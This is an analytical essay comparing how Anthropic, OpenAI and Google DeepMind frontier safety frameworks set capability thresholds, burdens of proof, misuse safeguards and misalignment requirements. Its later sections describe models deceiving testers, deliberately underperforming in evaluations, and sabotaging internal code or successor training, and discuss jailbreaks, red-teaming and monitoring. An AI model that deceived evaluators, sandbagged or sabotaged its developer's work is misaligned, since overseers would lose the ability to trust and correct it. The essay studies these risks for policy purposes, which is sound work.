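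Anthropic says that it could have avoided the problem by defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to achieve, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. That is a reasonable defence of changing the policy openly. A critic can answer that safeguards that were impossible to achieve justified rewriting the safeguard requirements, which Anthropic also did, but not dropping the duty to show that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic could have kept that duty with a milder consequence for failing it, such as publication of the doubt, outside review or a delay.

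### How the wording of a threshold moves the burden

A company can also shift the burden of proof by redefining the threshold, even if its rules of evidence stay the same. The more capable a model must be to meet the definition, the easier it is to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model reaches it only if it can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do work from design to deployment that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The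 weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

The revised description requires less severe harm but more help from the model. A model that speeds up an expert team without replacing any expert might have met the old description but would not meet the new one. The new description is easier to test, however, because a tester can compare the model with a specialist's work, while "significantly help" sets no standard for comparison.

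The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. In version 2.2, a model crossed it if it could bring about two years of effective growth in computing power in one year. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms multiplied this by 2.8 and improvements after training by another 3. That gives effective growth of about 35-fold a year. Two years of such growth is 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

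Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has ever observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend seems likely to speed up progress further.

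Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If the baseline is ninefold growth a year, double the rate is 81-fold.

Suppose that AI progress ran at ninefold a year before AI tools contributed much and still does, but that without those tools it would by now have slowed to threefold. Threefold growth a year compounds to ninefold over two years, so the tools have doubled the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. The threshold is still not met, because doubling the fastest past rate would take 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic considered this kind of case in the changelog to version 3.4 and confirmed that it would not count, since the trend might then continue steadily and not accelerate. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

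Under this definition, Anthropic must find a doubling against two baselines before the threshold is met, which is a heavy rule-in requirement. The requirement on the cause is light, because the cause only has to be plausible. Anthropic may also "observe or expect" the doubling, so it does not have to wait for evidence that the doubling has occurred.

Anthropic has already relied on the word "expect". In a stock-market filing in November 2026, it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that this model had not met it. The two statements are compatible because either a trend or a single model can cross the threshold. The margin was narrow. On METR's calculation, Zinner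 writes, the figures in Anthropic's private August risk report implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers there and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Under Version 2, those opinions would have counted as a failure to rule the threshold out.

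OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, its most severe, shows how much the evidence needed can depend on a threshold's wording. A model can reach it by producing a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could confirm it, the accelerated process would already have produced several generations of models. The other route, a research agent better than human scientists, is a leading indicator and can be tested sooner.

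### OpenAI's scorecard and the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's first framework, the beta of December 2023, graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories, both before and after safeguards: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower.

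OpenAI fixed the consequences of each level but described each one in a sentence or two, and its staff had to decide which description fitted a model. A model between medium and high had to receive one of the two. OpenAI tested cautiously, preparing versions of the model for the misuse in question to find the worst known case, but it set no rule for whether to round a borderline model up or down.

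The beta also let OpenAI rely on safeguards instead of settling how capable a model was. A model graded high before safeguards could drop to medium once OpenAI trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and the second grade determined whether OpenAI could release it. OpenAI therefore had less reason to resolve doubts about the model's underlying ability. Under version 2, OpenAI uses a Capabilities Report to decide on ability and a separate Safeguards Report to decide on protections, so a model stays High however well its safeguards work.

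OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two kinds of evidence about a model's abilities. Scalable evaluations are automated tests that OpenAI can run on every relevant model. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached High. Deep dives are slower investigations that check what the automated tests appear to show. They can include expert attempts to misuse the model, assessments by outside testers, or laboratory studies.

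OpenAI's Preparedness team sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If all the automated scores are below their indicative thresholds, the group "may conclude" that the model does not have High capability. If any score reaches its threshold, the group can find that the model has High capability or ask for a deep dive first. The group bases its final judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the methods were.

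The phrase "may conclude" can be read in two ways. It could mean that low automated scores are sufficient, so nobody has to argue that the model lacks the ability. That is a rule-in standard with an early alarm, much like Anthropic's version 1.0 without the stated margin. Or it could mean that low scores allow the conclusion without requiring it, so the group should still ask whether the tests were good enough. OpenAI's view that any one round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities supports the second reading, since a low lower bound is weak evidence that a model is safe.

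Under the first reading, a busy group would clear a model on the automated scores alone, while under the second it would do so only after satisfying itself that elicitation was adequate. The framework permits both readings, so an outsider who sees only that the group found a model below High cannot tell which one it followed.

Deep dives matter most when a model's score on the automated tests has crossed the threshold. Those tests are proxies, and OpenAI expects some models to cross the threshold without having the real ability. A deep dive can then clear the model or confirm that it has the ability. If the deep dive is inconclusive, OpenAI's framework doesn't specify an outcome, whereas version 2 of Anthropic's policy would have required the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can still recommend those safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI has several times treated a model as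 High without definitive evidence that it was, but version 2 of its framework doesn't oblige it to continue doing so.

Anthropic had to argue in its Capability Report that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, and a reader could reject the report if the argument was weak. OpenAI's Capabilities Report collects findings for its Safety Advisory Group to weigh. Nobody at OpenAI has to sign a statement that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, so the report can't be rejected for failing to support one.

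In August 2026, OpenAI said that a model called Astra might reach Critical, the higher threshold, in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that it now believed the model met the threshold.

These rules may soon change, because OpenAI is rewriting its framework after a security breach in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. If OpenAI adopted this as a rule, it would have to make an argument for safety whether or not a model had reached High, so a finding that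 a model was below the threshold would no longer end the inquiry. So far OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework for these practices.

### Google DeepMind's alerts and its judgement of acceptable risk

Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework used a trigger similar to the one in Anthropic's first policy. If a model set off the alert on an early-warning evaluation, Google would draw up a response plan that took into account the level concerned, the test results and its deployment plans for the model. If no alert went off, the framework required nothing more.

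Version 2.0, published in February 2025, described the step after the alert in more detail. Google would assess how close the model was to the critical level and analyse the risk, with outside experts where needed. The response could range from extra testing, if the model was still far from the level, to halting deployment or development until adequate protections were ready.

At Google, an alert has always started an inquiry into whether a model has reached the critical level, rather than establishing that it has. The alert is a cautious first step, but the early versions of Google's framework didn't specify how sure Google had to be before concluding that a model that had set off the alert was still below the critical level. Under version 2 of Anthropic's framework, Anthropic would have had to apply the stronger safeguards if it faced the same uncertainty, whereas Google had to have a plan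 but could choose what went into it.

Since the September 2025 revision, Google's assessors determine not only whether a model has reached the level but also whether the risk is acceptable, given the model's capabilities and safeguards. Flynn and colleagues described the new process as a holistic assessment that ends with an explicit determination of whether the risk is acceptable.

In 2024, Google defined its first biological threshold by a model's ability to significantly enable a non-expert to develop a known biological threat capable of causing mass casualties. Version 3.0 of its framework defined the CBRN threshold by consequence, as uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds to the expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm depends on the model's skill, but also on how many people would try, how often they would succeed and what damage they would do. Tests of the model's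 skill are therefore not enough to show whether it has reached the threshold. Two careful assessors with the same test scores could reach different conclusions because they expect different numbers of attackers.

Under version 3.1, Google's duty to argue for safety increases from a judgement of acceptable risk at a Tracked Capability Level to a safety case at a Critical Capability Level. Each duty applies only after a finding that the model has reached that level.

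Google says how it treats an inconclusive assessment for only one of these levels, the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model then counts as having reached. For CBRN, the model must actually create a material risk to reach the tracked level, or add to expected harm to reach the critical one, and Google does not say how it treats an inconclusive assessment of either. A lenient reader would conclude that an unproven risk does not count, while a strict one would point out that Google must determine that risk is acceptable and can hardly do so without knowing whether the model meets these conditions.

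The wording of Google's published assessments leans towards the strict reading. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk separately against the critical and tracked levels, and has a section on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in them. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in the summary of its frontier safety assessment, could not rule out several thresholds.

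### The 35% model under the current texts

The hypothetical model from the beginning scores 35% against a danger threshold of 50%, and its true pass rate may be anywhere from 20% to 55%. The table shows how it would be treated under each company's latest text, with Anthropic's version 2.2 included for comparison.

| Framework | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (superseded) | Ordinary protections, because crossing is "unlikely" | ASL-3 protections, because the evidence is not strong |
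| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Ordinary protections, because Anthropic does not believe the threshold crossed | Same, but Anthropic explains the doubt and justifies the risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Not High, if 35% is under the indicative threshold | Safety Advisory Group asks for a deep dive; no set outcome if it is inconclusive |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | No alert, if the alert threshold is above 35% | Alert or tracked level reached; release only if Google judges the risk acceptable |

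Under the lenient reading, none of the three current texts requires restrictions on this model. Under the strict reading, only Google's requires a judgement that the risk is acceptable, and only if the model has reached a tracked level. Under the strict reading of OpenAI's text, the group would examine the model more closely but could still release it with ordinary protections.

For OpenAI and Google, the outcome depends on a number that the frameworks leave open. If OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 30%, the model would exceed it and the group would have to consider whether the model was High. At 45%, the group could clear the model without a deep dive. Google places its alert slightly below the critical level, which suggests a figure nearer to 45% than to 30%, so this model would probably not trigger the alert. Both companies could also compare the top of the range, 55%, with the threshold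 instead of the score itself. That would turn the same alert into a rule-out test, but neither framework requires it.

Version 2.2 is the only text in the table under which the doubt itself could have changed the outcome. Suppose the model passed 7 of 20 tasks and the testers had no prior opinion about it. The probability that its true pass rate is above 50% is then about 9%. Someone who reads "unlikely" in its everyday sense could accept that probability and leave the model under ASL-2.

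But Anthropic had also promised to allow for improvements in the months after testing. If better tools and prompts might add ten points to the pass rate, a model with a true rate above 40% today could cross the threshold before the next test. The probability that the true rate is above 40% is about 35%, so Anthropic could no longer call a crossing unlikely and would have had to treat the model as though it had surpassed the threshold.

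More testing could have changed the answer. With 70 passes in 200 tasks, the probability that the true rate is above 40% falls to about 7%. Running the larger test could therefore have allowed Anthropic to release the model without ASL-3 safeguards under version 2.2. Under version 3.4, the larger test gives Anthropic better support for its statement of belief, but the model's treatment need not change.

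## What must be shown about safeguards once a threshold is reached

Once a company finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or decides to treat it as though it had, it has to judge whether the model's safeguards are good enough. All three companies have at some point promised not to release such a model until they had shown that its safeguards worked. This burden of proof is easier to accept at this stage than during capability testing, because a model with unclear test results may be harmless, but a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous unless something prevents its misuse.

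The companies differ on how much they must show and for which uses of the model. Anthropic has since turned most of its own requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. The companies' rules are most developed for misuse by people, especially to make biological and chemical weapons. Separate rules cover harm that a model might cause through misalignment.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

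Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 standard before any of its models needed it. Version 1.0 named particular operational and technical safeguards. From version 2.0, the standard specified what the safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic explains in its changelog that it made this change so it could adapt the safeguards as its understanding improved. The standard combined a Deployment Standard, which covered misuse of the model through Anthropic's products, with a Security Standard, which covered theft of the model's weights. A model that could help novices make CBRN weapons needed both.

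For the Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to meet seven criteria under version 2.2:

- **Threat modelling:** make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways an attacker could misuse the model catastrophically.
- **Defence in depth:** build several layers of protection, so that one layer can catch what another misses.
- **Red-teaming:** have people attack the system, and show that realistic attackers would be highly unlikely to succeed consistently.
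- **Rapid remediation:** show that it would find and fix jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) before they meaningfully increased the danger.
- **Monitoring:** state in advance what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted range of risk, and review that evidence regularly.
- **Trusted users:** set rules for giving vetted users a less restricted version, with other controls that provide equal assurance.
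- **Third-party environments:** document how the model would meet the same criteria on a partner's platform.

The red-teaming criterion comes closest to a measurable standard. Anthropic had to show that attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. This is a rule-out standard, but an occasional leak would not breach it, and neither would an answer that an attacker could have found in a textbook.

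Anthropic set no pass mark for red-teaming, either in hours or as a tolerable rate of successful attacks. It explained in a footnote that a principled pass mark would depend on factors such as how well it monitored use and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. For example, a jailbreak that takes experts forty hours to find is a much less serious failure if Anthropic closes it within a day than if it works for months. In the same footnote, Anthropic warned that a model might never pass if the company released its weights or let untrusted users fine-tune it without moderation, because fine-tuning probably removes safeguards easily.

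Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a plan for meeting the Deployment Standard. Under the plan, Anthropic would tailor access to the user and screen prompts and answers in real time with classifiers (smaller models trained to spot dangerous content). It would also check suspicious conversations more slowly with stronger models, and look for jailbreaks afterwards so that it could patch them. Anthropic called the plan non-binding, so it could replace any of these safeguards, and outsiders could hold it only to the seven criteria.

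The Security Standard required strong protection against most attackers, including criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not require this protection against states that target Anthropic specifically, or against roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. The case for this exemption therefore depended on Anthropic's evidence that the model was well below the next threshold.

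Anthropic recorded all this in a Safeguards Report, which had to make "an affirmative case for why we have satisfied" the standard. The company had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. If it could not make its case, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling, although it could use quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance. Version 2.2 thus set an explicit default for doubtful safeguards, as it did for doubtful test results.

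### What version 3 put in place of the ASL-3 case

Anthropic no longer has to write a Safeguards Report. A table in version 3.4 of its framework lists Anthropic's own plans for each threshold in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another. The recommendation for a strong argument about misuse is in the industry column, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own.

Anthropic's commitments for its own models come closest to its recommendations for the industry at the lowest threshold, which covers help for people with basic technical training. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. For its own models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers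 at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously but does not guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

Anthropic used to have to make an affirmative case about its safeguards, and it now promises a minimum set of measures. If attackers found a general jailbreak that Anthropic could not fix, but the classifiers still performed as well as the original ones, the affirmative case under version 2.2 would fail and Anthropic would have to restrict the model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would still be keeping its promise about the classifiers. It would have to revise its expectation of meeting the industry standard and discuss the change in its next Risk Report, but the policy would not require it to withdraw the model.

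The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is much wider for novel weapons. It recommends safeguards that even well-funded and expert teams would be unlikely to defeat reliably, with security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, but does not say that it expects to meet this standard itself. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them.

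In an appendix, Anthropic explains that it has found lists of controls too rigid for future capability levels and prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should make. Yet it asks the industry for such arguments while committing itself mainly to controls and projects. This is understandable, because a company can promise to run a classifier but cannot promise in advance that an argument about the classifier will succeed. But readers who know which controls Anthropic runs still do not know whether those controls are enough.

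In one situation, Anthropic commits to requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies if it has, or will imminently have, a model over its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also commits to matching its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of its own.

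These commitments combine a rule-out standard for the safeguards with a rule-in standard for the facts about competitors. If Anthropic is unsure how far ahead it is, or how careful its rivals are, the duty does not apply. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it has not promised to.

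The Risk Reports replace part of the old duty. In them, Anthropic must analyse the remaining risk, describe each model's safeguards, discuss how effective they are and say, where relevant, whether it believes it meets its own industry recommendations. So Anthropic has to tell the public if it lacks a strong argument, but it can still release the model. The reports also constrain Anthropic's later practice to some extent, because it must either keep to the safeguards it described or report noteworthy changes.

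GovAI defends this kind of change by arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company will not follow in practice. That argument is strong for protections against the most capable states, because Anthropic believes no company can build those protections alone. It is weaker for the lowest threshold, because Anthropic reports that the ASL-3 standard proved feasible. Anthropic could have kept a binding affirmative case for that threshold and moved only the higher standards into its recommendations.

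### OpenAI's change of method

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI ran the same tests on a model with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards determined how much security the model needed, and the score with safeguards had to be Medium or lower for the model to be released.

OpenAI gave the example of a hypothetical model rated High for persuasion. The company would stop deployment, add safeguards and keep testing the model with and without them. It could deploy the model once the protected version scored Medium, kept that score through the rest of development, and had its score confirmed by outside auditors, if OpenAI could find qualified ones. The rule was strict in form because OpenAI had to produce a passing score, and the pass mark was easy to understand.

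In version 2, OpenAI called this the "flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". It did not explain the flaw, but an example shows it. An unprotected model might correctly answer 70 of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens. After OpenAI trains it to refuse such questions, it might refuse 95 and answer the other five correctly. Its score falls to 5%, but the model still has the knowledge, and an attacker who disguises the questions well enough could get the 70 correct answers.

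OpenAI had planned to test the safeguarded model in the worst known case, which could include known jailbreaks. That test would miss jailbreaks discovered later. It could also underrate safeguards that reduce the danger without changing the test score, such as banning abusive accounts quickly or giving access only to a few vetted laboratories.

Under version 2, OpenAI therefore assesses the safeguards themselves. Its staff first identify the plausible ways in which a deployment could lead to severe harm, then choose safeguards against each, and then decide how to measure each safeguard and what level of performance it must reach. OpenAI calls that level an efficacy threshold. For misuse, each plausible known route to harm must be covered by at least one of three claims:

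| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | Red-team success for a given amount of resources; results of jailbreak bounties |
| Usage monitoring | Monitors stop or catch abusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Share of harmful use detected; time taken to patch a known jailbreak |
| Trust-based access | The people with access will not use the model for severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse |

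The claims can compensate for one another, a trade-off that a test score could not show. A model that refuses unreliably might still be safe enough for a small group of identified users, while a model that OpenAI makes available to everyone needs strong refusals or fast monitoring.

OpenAI's Safeguards Report sets out the routes to harm, the safeguards against each, evidence that those safeguards work, an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capability and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, but in both kinds of report only Anthropic had to argue for a conclusion.

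The group has three options. It can recommend deployment if "it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk". It can ask for more evaluation of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or a different form of deployment, such as a more limited release. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations targeted and non-disruptive.

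This is a rule-out standard, and a much clearer one than OpenAI's rule for deciding whether a model has reached High. If the evidence about the safeguards is inconclusive, the group cannot be confident, so it has to ask for more evidence or better protection while the model is held back. An inconclusive deep dive into the model's abilities does not lead to these steps.

OpenAI has to show less about its safeguards after release. It reviews them only if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to make the case for its safeguards again every year, even if nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI also expects to reuse safeguards and to need few new ones for most deployments. Reuse is reasonable for identical filters on similar models, but less so if the new model is better at something the filters were not built to catch.

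The Safeguards Report and the claims in the table are meant for High models. For Critical, OpenAI's framework specifies no safeguards and says OpenAI will halt further development until it has defined them. The lack of defined safeguards became a practical problem with Astra, the subject of OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's safety case

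In version 1.0 of its framework, Google described graded levels of deployment protection. The lowest was ordinary safety training and filters, followed by measures aimed at a particular dangerous ability, then safeguards that had to meet a robustness target before release, and finally preventing access to the ability altogether. Google had not yet decided which level each critical threshold required, so a model that reached a threshold had no fixed standard to meet.

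In version 2.0, Google replaced the levels with a procedure and no longer said in advance which safeguards a model needed. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would develop safeguards against misuse alongside a safety case, which it defined as "an assessable argument". Google had to argue in the safety case that the safeguards it had chosen were enough, and a governance body within the company had to approve the case before general release.

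In version 3.0, Google extended the procedure to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities because, as Flynn and colleagues explained, such use can be dangerous even if no outsider has access. The extension does not cover misuse. Under version 3.1, Google must reduce the remaining misuse risk to an acceptable level only for external deployment, not for internal use or further development, so its own staff could use a model over the CBRN threshold without any finding that the misuse safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's version 2.2 applied its Deployment Standard to employees as well as customers, though for internal use it allowed access controls and monitoring in place of intensive red-teaming.

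Under version 3.1, Google uses the safety case to help judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. For misuse, it also considers how well the safeguards work, how wide the deployment is, how frequent and severe similar misuse has been, and what other public models can do. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also says safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

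Google has more freedom over security. For each threshold, it recommends a level of protection for the weights of models that exceed it, but it can accept a lower level if it judges that adequate, for instance because others protect similar models to the same degree. It can also release the weights openly if it judges the benefits to outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes its higher security standard for misuse but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

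### How close the reports come to a safety case

Only Google uses the term "safety case" for its own documents, but all three companies' reports have some of the parts that Buhl and colleagues require, such as a defined scope.

| Document | Objective | Must it argue that the objective is met? | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Safeguards Report, version 2.2 | Meet the ASL-3 criteria | Yes | Models that need ASL-3, including those on partners' platforms |
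| Anthropic's Risk Report, version 3.4 | No fixed level of risk | It must say whether, and if so why, the benefits justify the risk | All public models and some internal ones |
| OpenAI's Safeguards Report, version 2 | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently" minimised | No, the advisory group draws the conclusion | One proposed deployment |
| Google DeepMind's safety case, version 3.1 | Acceptable residual risk | Yes | Models at a critical level, in external or high-risk internal use |

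Anthropic's old Safeguards Report and Google's safety case are the closest matches, because each requires the company to make an argument that a reviewer can reject. Both are less demanding than Buhl and colleagues' example, in which the developer sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. Google's case would not satisfy Feakins and colleagues either, because they want the argument to begin with the design of the system, and Google starts building its case while it is choosing safeguards for a dangerous model.

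### How competitors' models affect the standard

A company can also find it easier to show that its safeguards suffice if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with few protections, because an attacker who can use that model gains little from breaking into a better-guarded one.

Google builds this reasoning into its ordinary assessment. It says the added risk from its own release is likely to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI's advisory group also looks at other companies' deployments, but OpenAI sets conditions for lowering its required safeguards in response. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards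 more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's version 2.2 had a less visible allowance. Red-teamers compared the model's help with "other available tools", so a rival's unprotected model could have made the test easier to pass. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must explain any major use of the comparison. If it judges that AI systems like its own across the industry pose a high level of risk, and partly justifies going ahead by its small share of that risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

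The argument from competitors is sound for a single release but less so when every company uses it, because each release then lowers the standard for the next. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits this effect, and the company says the requirement is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Google's rule for external deployment has no equivalent limit.

### The dispute over "sufficiently minimize"

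When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (PF), it said it had set stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, disagreed the same day. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he granted that OpenAI was now thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't address the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

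He argues that the phrase does not specify when the company can stop. If expert attackers needed an average of 20 hours to find a jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions, one advisory group could call that sufficient because few terrorists have such skills, while another could demand 500 hours because a single expert could publish the result. Both would be applying OpenAI's text correctly. The company has the burden of proof in either case, but without a stated standard, that burden may be very easy to meet.

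OpenAI replies in its appendix that it offers the safeguards and measurements there as illustrations, not as a definitive checklist, and that many of the techniques "require further research". Google's remark about subjective analysis and Anthropic's refusal to set a pass mark for red-teaming rest on the same view, that the science does not yet support a fixed number and that experts must weigh the evidence for each release.

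A rough calculation shows why a number for the whole risk would be hard to defend. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to make a biological weapon, refusals and filters stop 99% of them, and monitoring catches nine of the remaining ten. If the one who gets through has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a mass-casualty attack, the yearly risk is about one in a thousand. That is 10,000 times the limit of one in ten million in the example from Buhl and colleagues.

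But the result depends mostly on guesses. If only ten people a year try, the risk is a hundred times lower with the same safeguards. The calculation also assumes that monitoring works as well on people who beat the filters as on everybody else, but a disguise that fools the filter may well fool the monitor too. If monitoring catches only half of the ten who beat the filters, five get through and the risk is five times higher. OpenAI has no reliable way to measure the number of attackers or their chance of success, so a precise limit on the total would look more rigorous than it was.

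This defence is weaker for individual safeguards, because OpenAI can measure them. If red-teamers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, OpenAI can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about one in a thousand. The result would not cover new kinds of attack, but OpenAI could still state in advance the highest success rate it would accept. It already commits to choosing an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it does not give any of the thresholds in its framework or say how demanding they must be.

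OpenAI could therefore answer much of the objection without claiming to know the total risk, by publishing the red-teaming effort that a safeguard must withstand, the share of abuse that monitors must detect and the time allowed for closing a jailbreak. This would have drawbacks, since attackers would learn how much effort they needed and staff might aim at the published figures and neglect other weaknesses. The beta framework also shows why a number shouldn't be chosen only because it is clear, since its pass mark was precise but measured the wrong thing. Even so, published thresholds would let outsiders check whether OpenAI had reason to be confident and see if it later accepted weaker evidence.

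## What must be shown about misalignment

A company can watch its customers for misuse. Misalignment is a danger from the model itself, which could act against its developer before any customer has used it and could behave better in tests than in real work. The current frameworks of all three companies address misalignment, but they require a company to act on it only after finding that the model has some worrying ability. Suspecting that a model is pursuing its own aims does not by itself oblige a company to restrict it. Anthropic's reporting rules are a partial exception, and OpenAI went further in a series of statements from August 2026, which are not part of its framework.

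Starting with ability is sensible because a model that cannot do serious harm by itself is not a serious threat, whatever its aims, and testers can measure skills more easily than aims. But a model that deceives its testers can spoil the tests meant to show it is harmless. A weak model that lies is also a warning about the training method, which the company will probably use again on a stronger successor. If the company waits until the successor crosses a threshold, it will have to solve under pressure a problem it could have studied in a harmless model.

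### Anthropic's affirmative case

In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic tied misalignment to a threshold called AI R&D-4, at which a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher at the company. For a model at that threshold, the company had to develop an affirmative case that identified the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. The case would describe, "as relevant", evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, safeguards such as monitoring, and Anthropic's overall reasoning. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the companies' policies, quotes this clause as Anthropic's entry on misalignment.

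Anthropic could have made such a case without proving that the model's aims were good. For example, it might have identified the risk that a model writing training code would plant a flaw in its successor, and shown that reviewers and monitoring software checked every change. The clause is a rule-out standard, since Anthropic had to argue that the risk was acceptable. But Anthropic did not define "acceptable", and the words "as relevant" let it decide how much evidence about alignment the case needed.

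At the AI R&D-4 threshold, the affirmative case mattered more than the other safeguard, the ASL-3 Security Standard. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from that standard's scope in May 2025, it explained that the threats at this threshold generally did not depend on stolen weights and involved AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". Strong protection against theft does little to stop sabotage by a model that the company itself runs and allows to edit its code.

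Anthropic also had to write the case if it could not show that a model was below AI R&D-4, because it then had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Doubt about the model's alignment did not trigger this requirement. A model that failed the two-to-eight-hour software tasks counted as below both research thresholds, even if it had behaved badly in alignment tests. Anthropic still listed the danger that an AI system might try to subvert its operators' goals among the future risks that would lead it to refine the policy.

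The next threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic wrote that it expected to require an affirmative case at this threshold too, along with at least ASL-4 security. A model that drives research at that pace has far more opportunities to interfere with its successors, so the case would need to be stronger, but Anthropic did not say what more the case would have to show.

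### What version 3 asks about sabotage

Anthropic no longer has to write either affirmative case. Version 3.4 of its framework sets a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A system reaches it if heavy reliance on the system, its extensive access to sensitive assets, and its moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge together make it plausible that it could carry out sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could influence the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety.

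This threshold is lower than AI R&D-4 in two respects. A system can reach it without being able to replace a researcher, and sabotage only has to be plausible. The threshold also depends on how Anthropic uses the system, so a model could cross it because the company gave it more access, even if its skills stayed the same. Anthropic does not need evidence that the model has harmful goals, because it asks what the system could do if something directed it towards sabotage.

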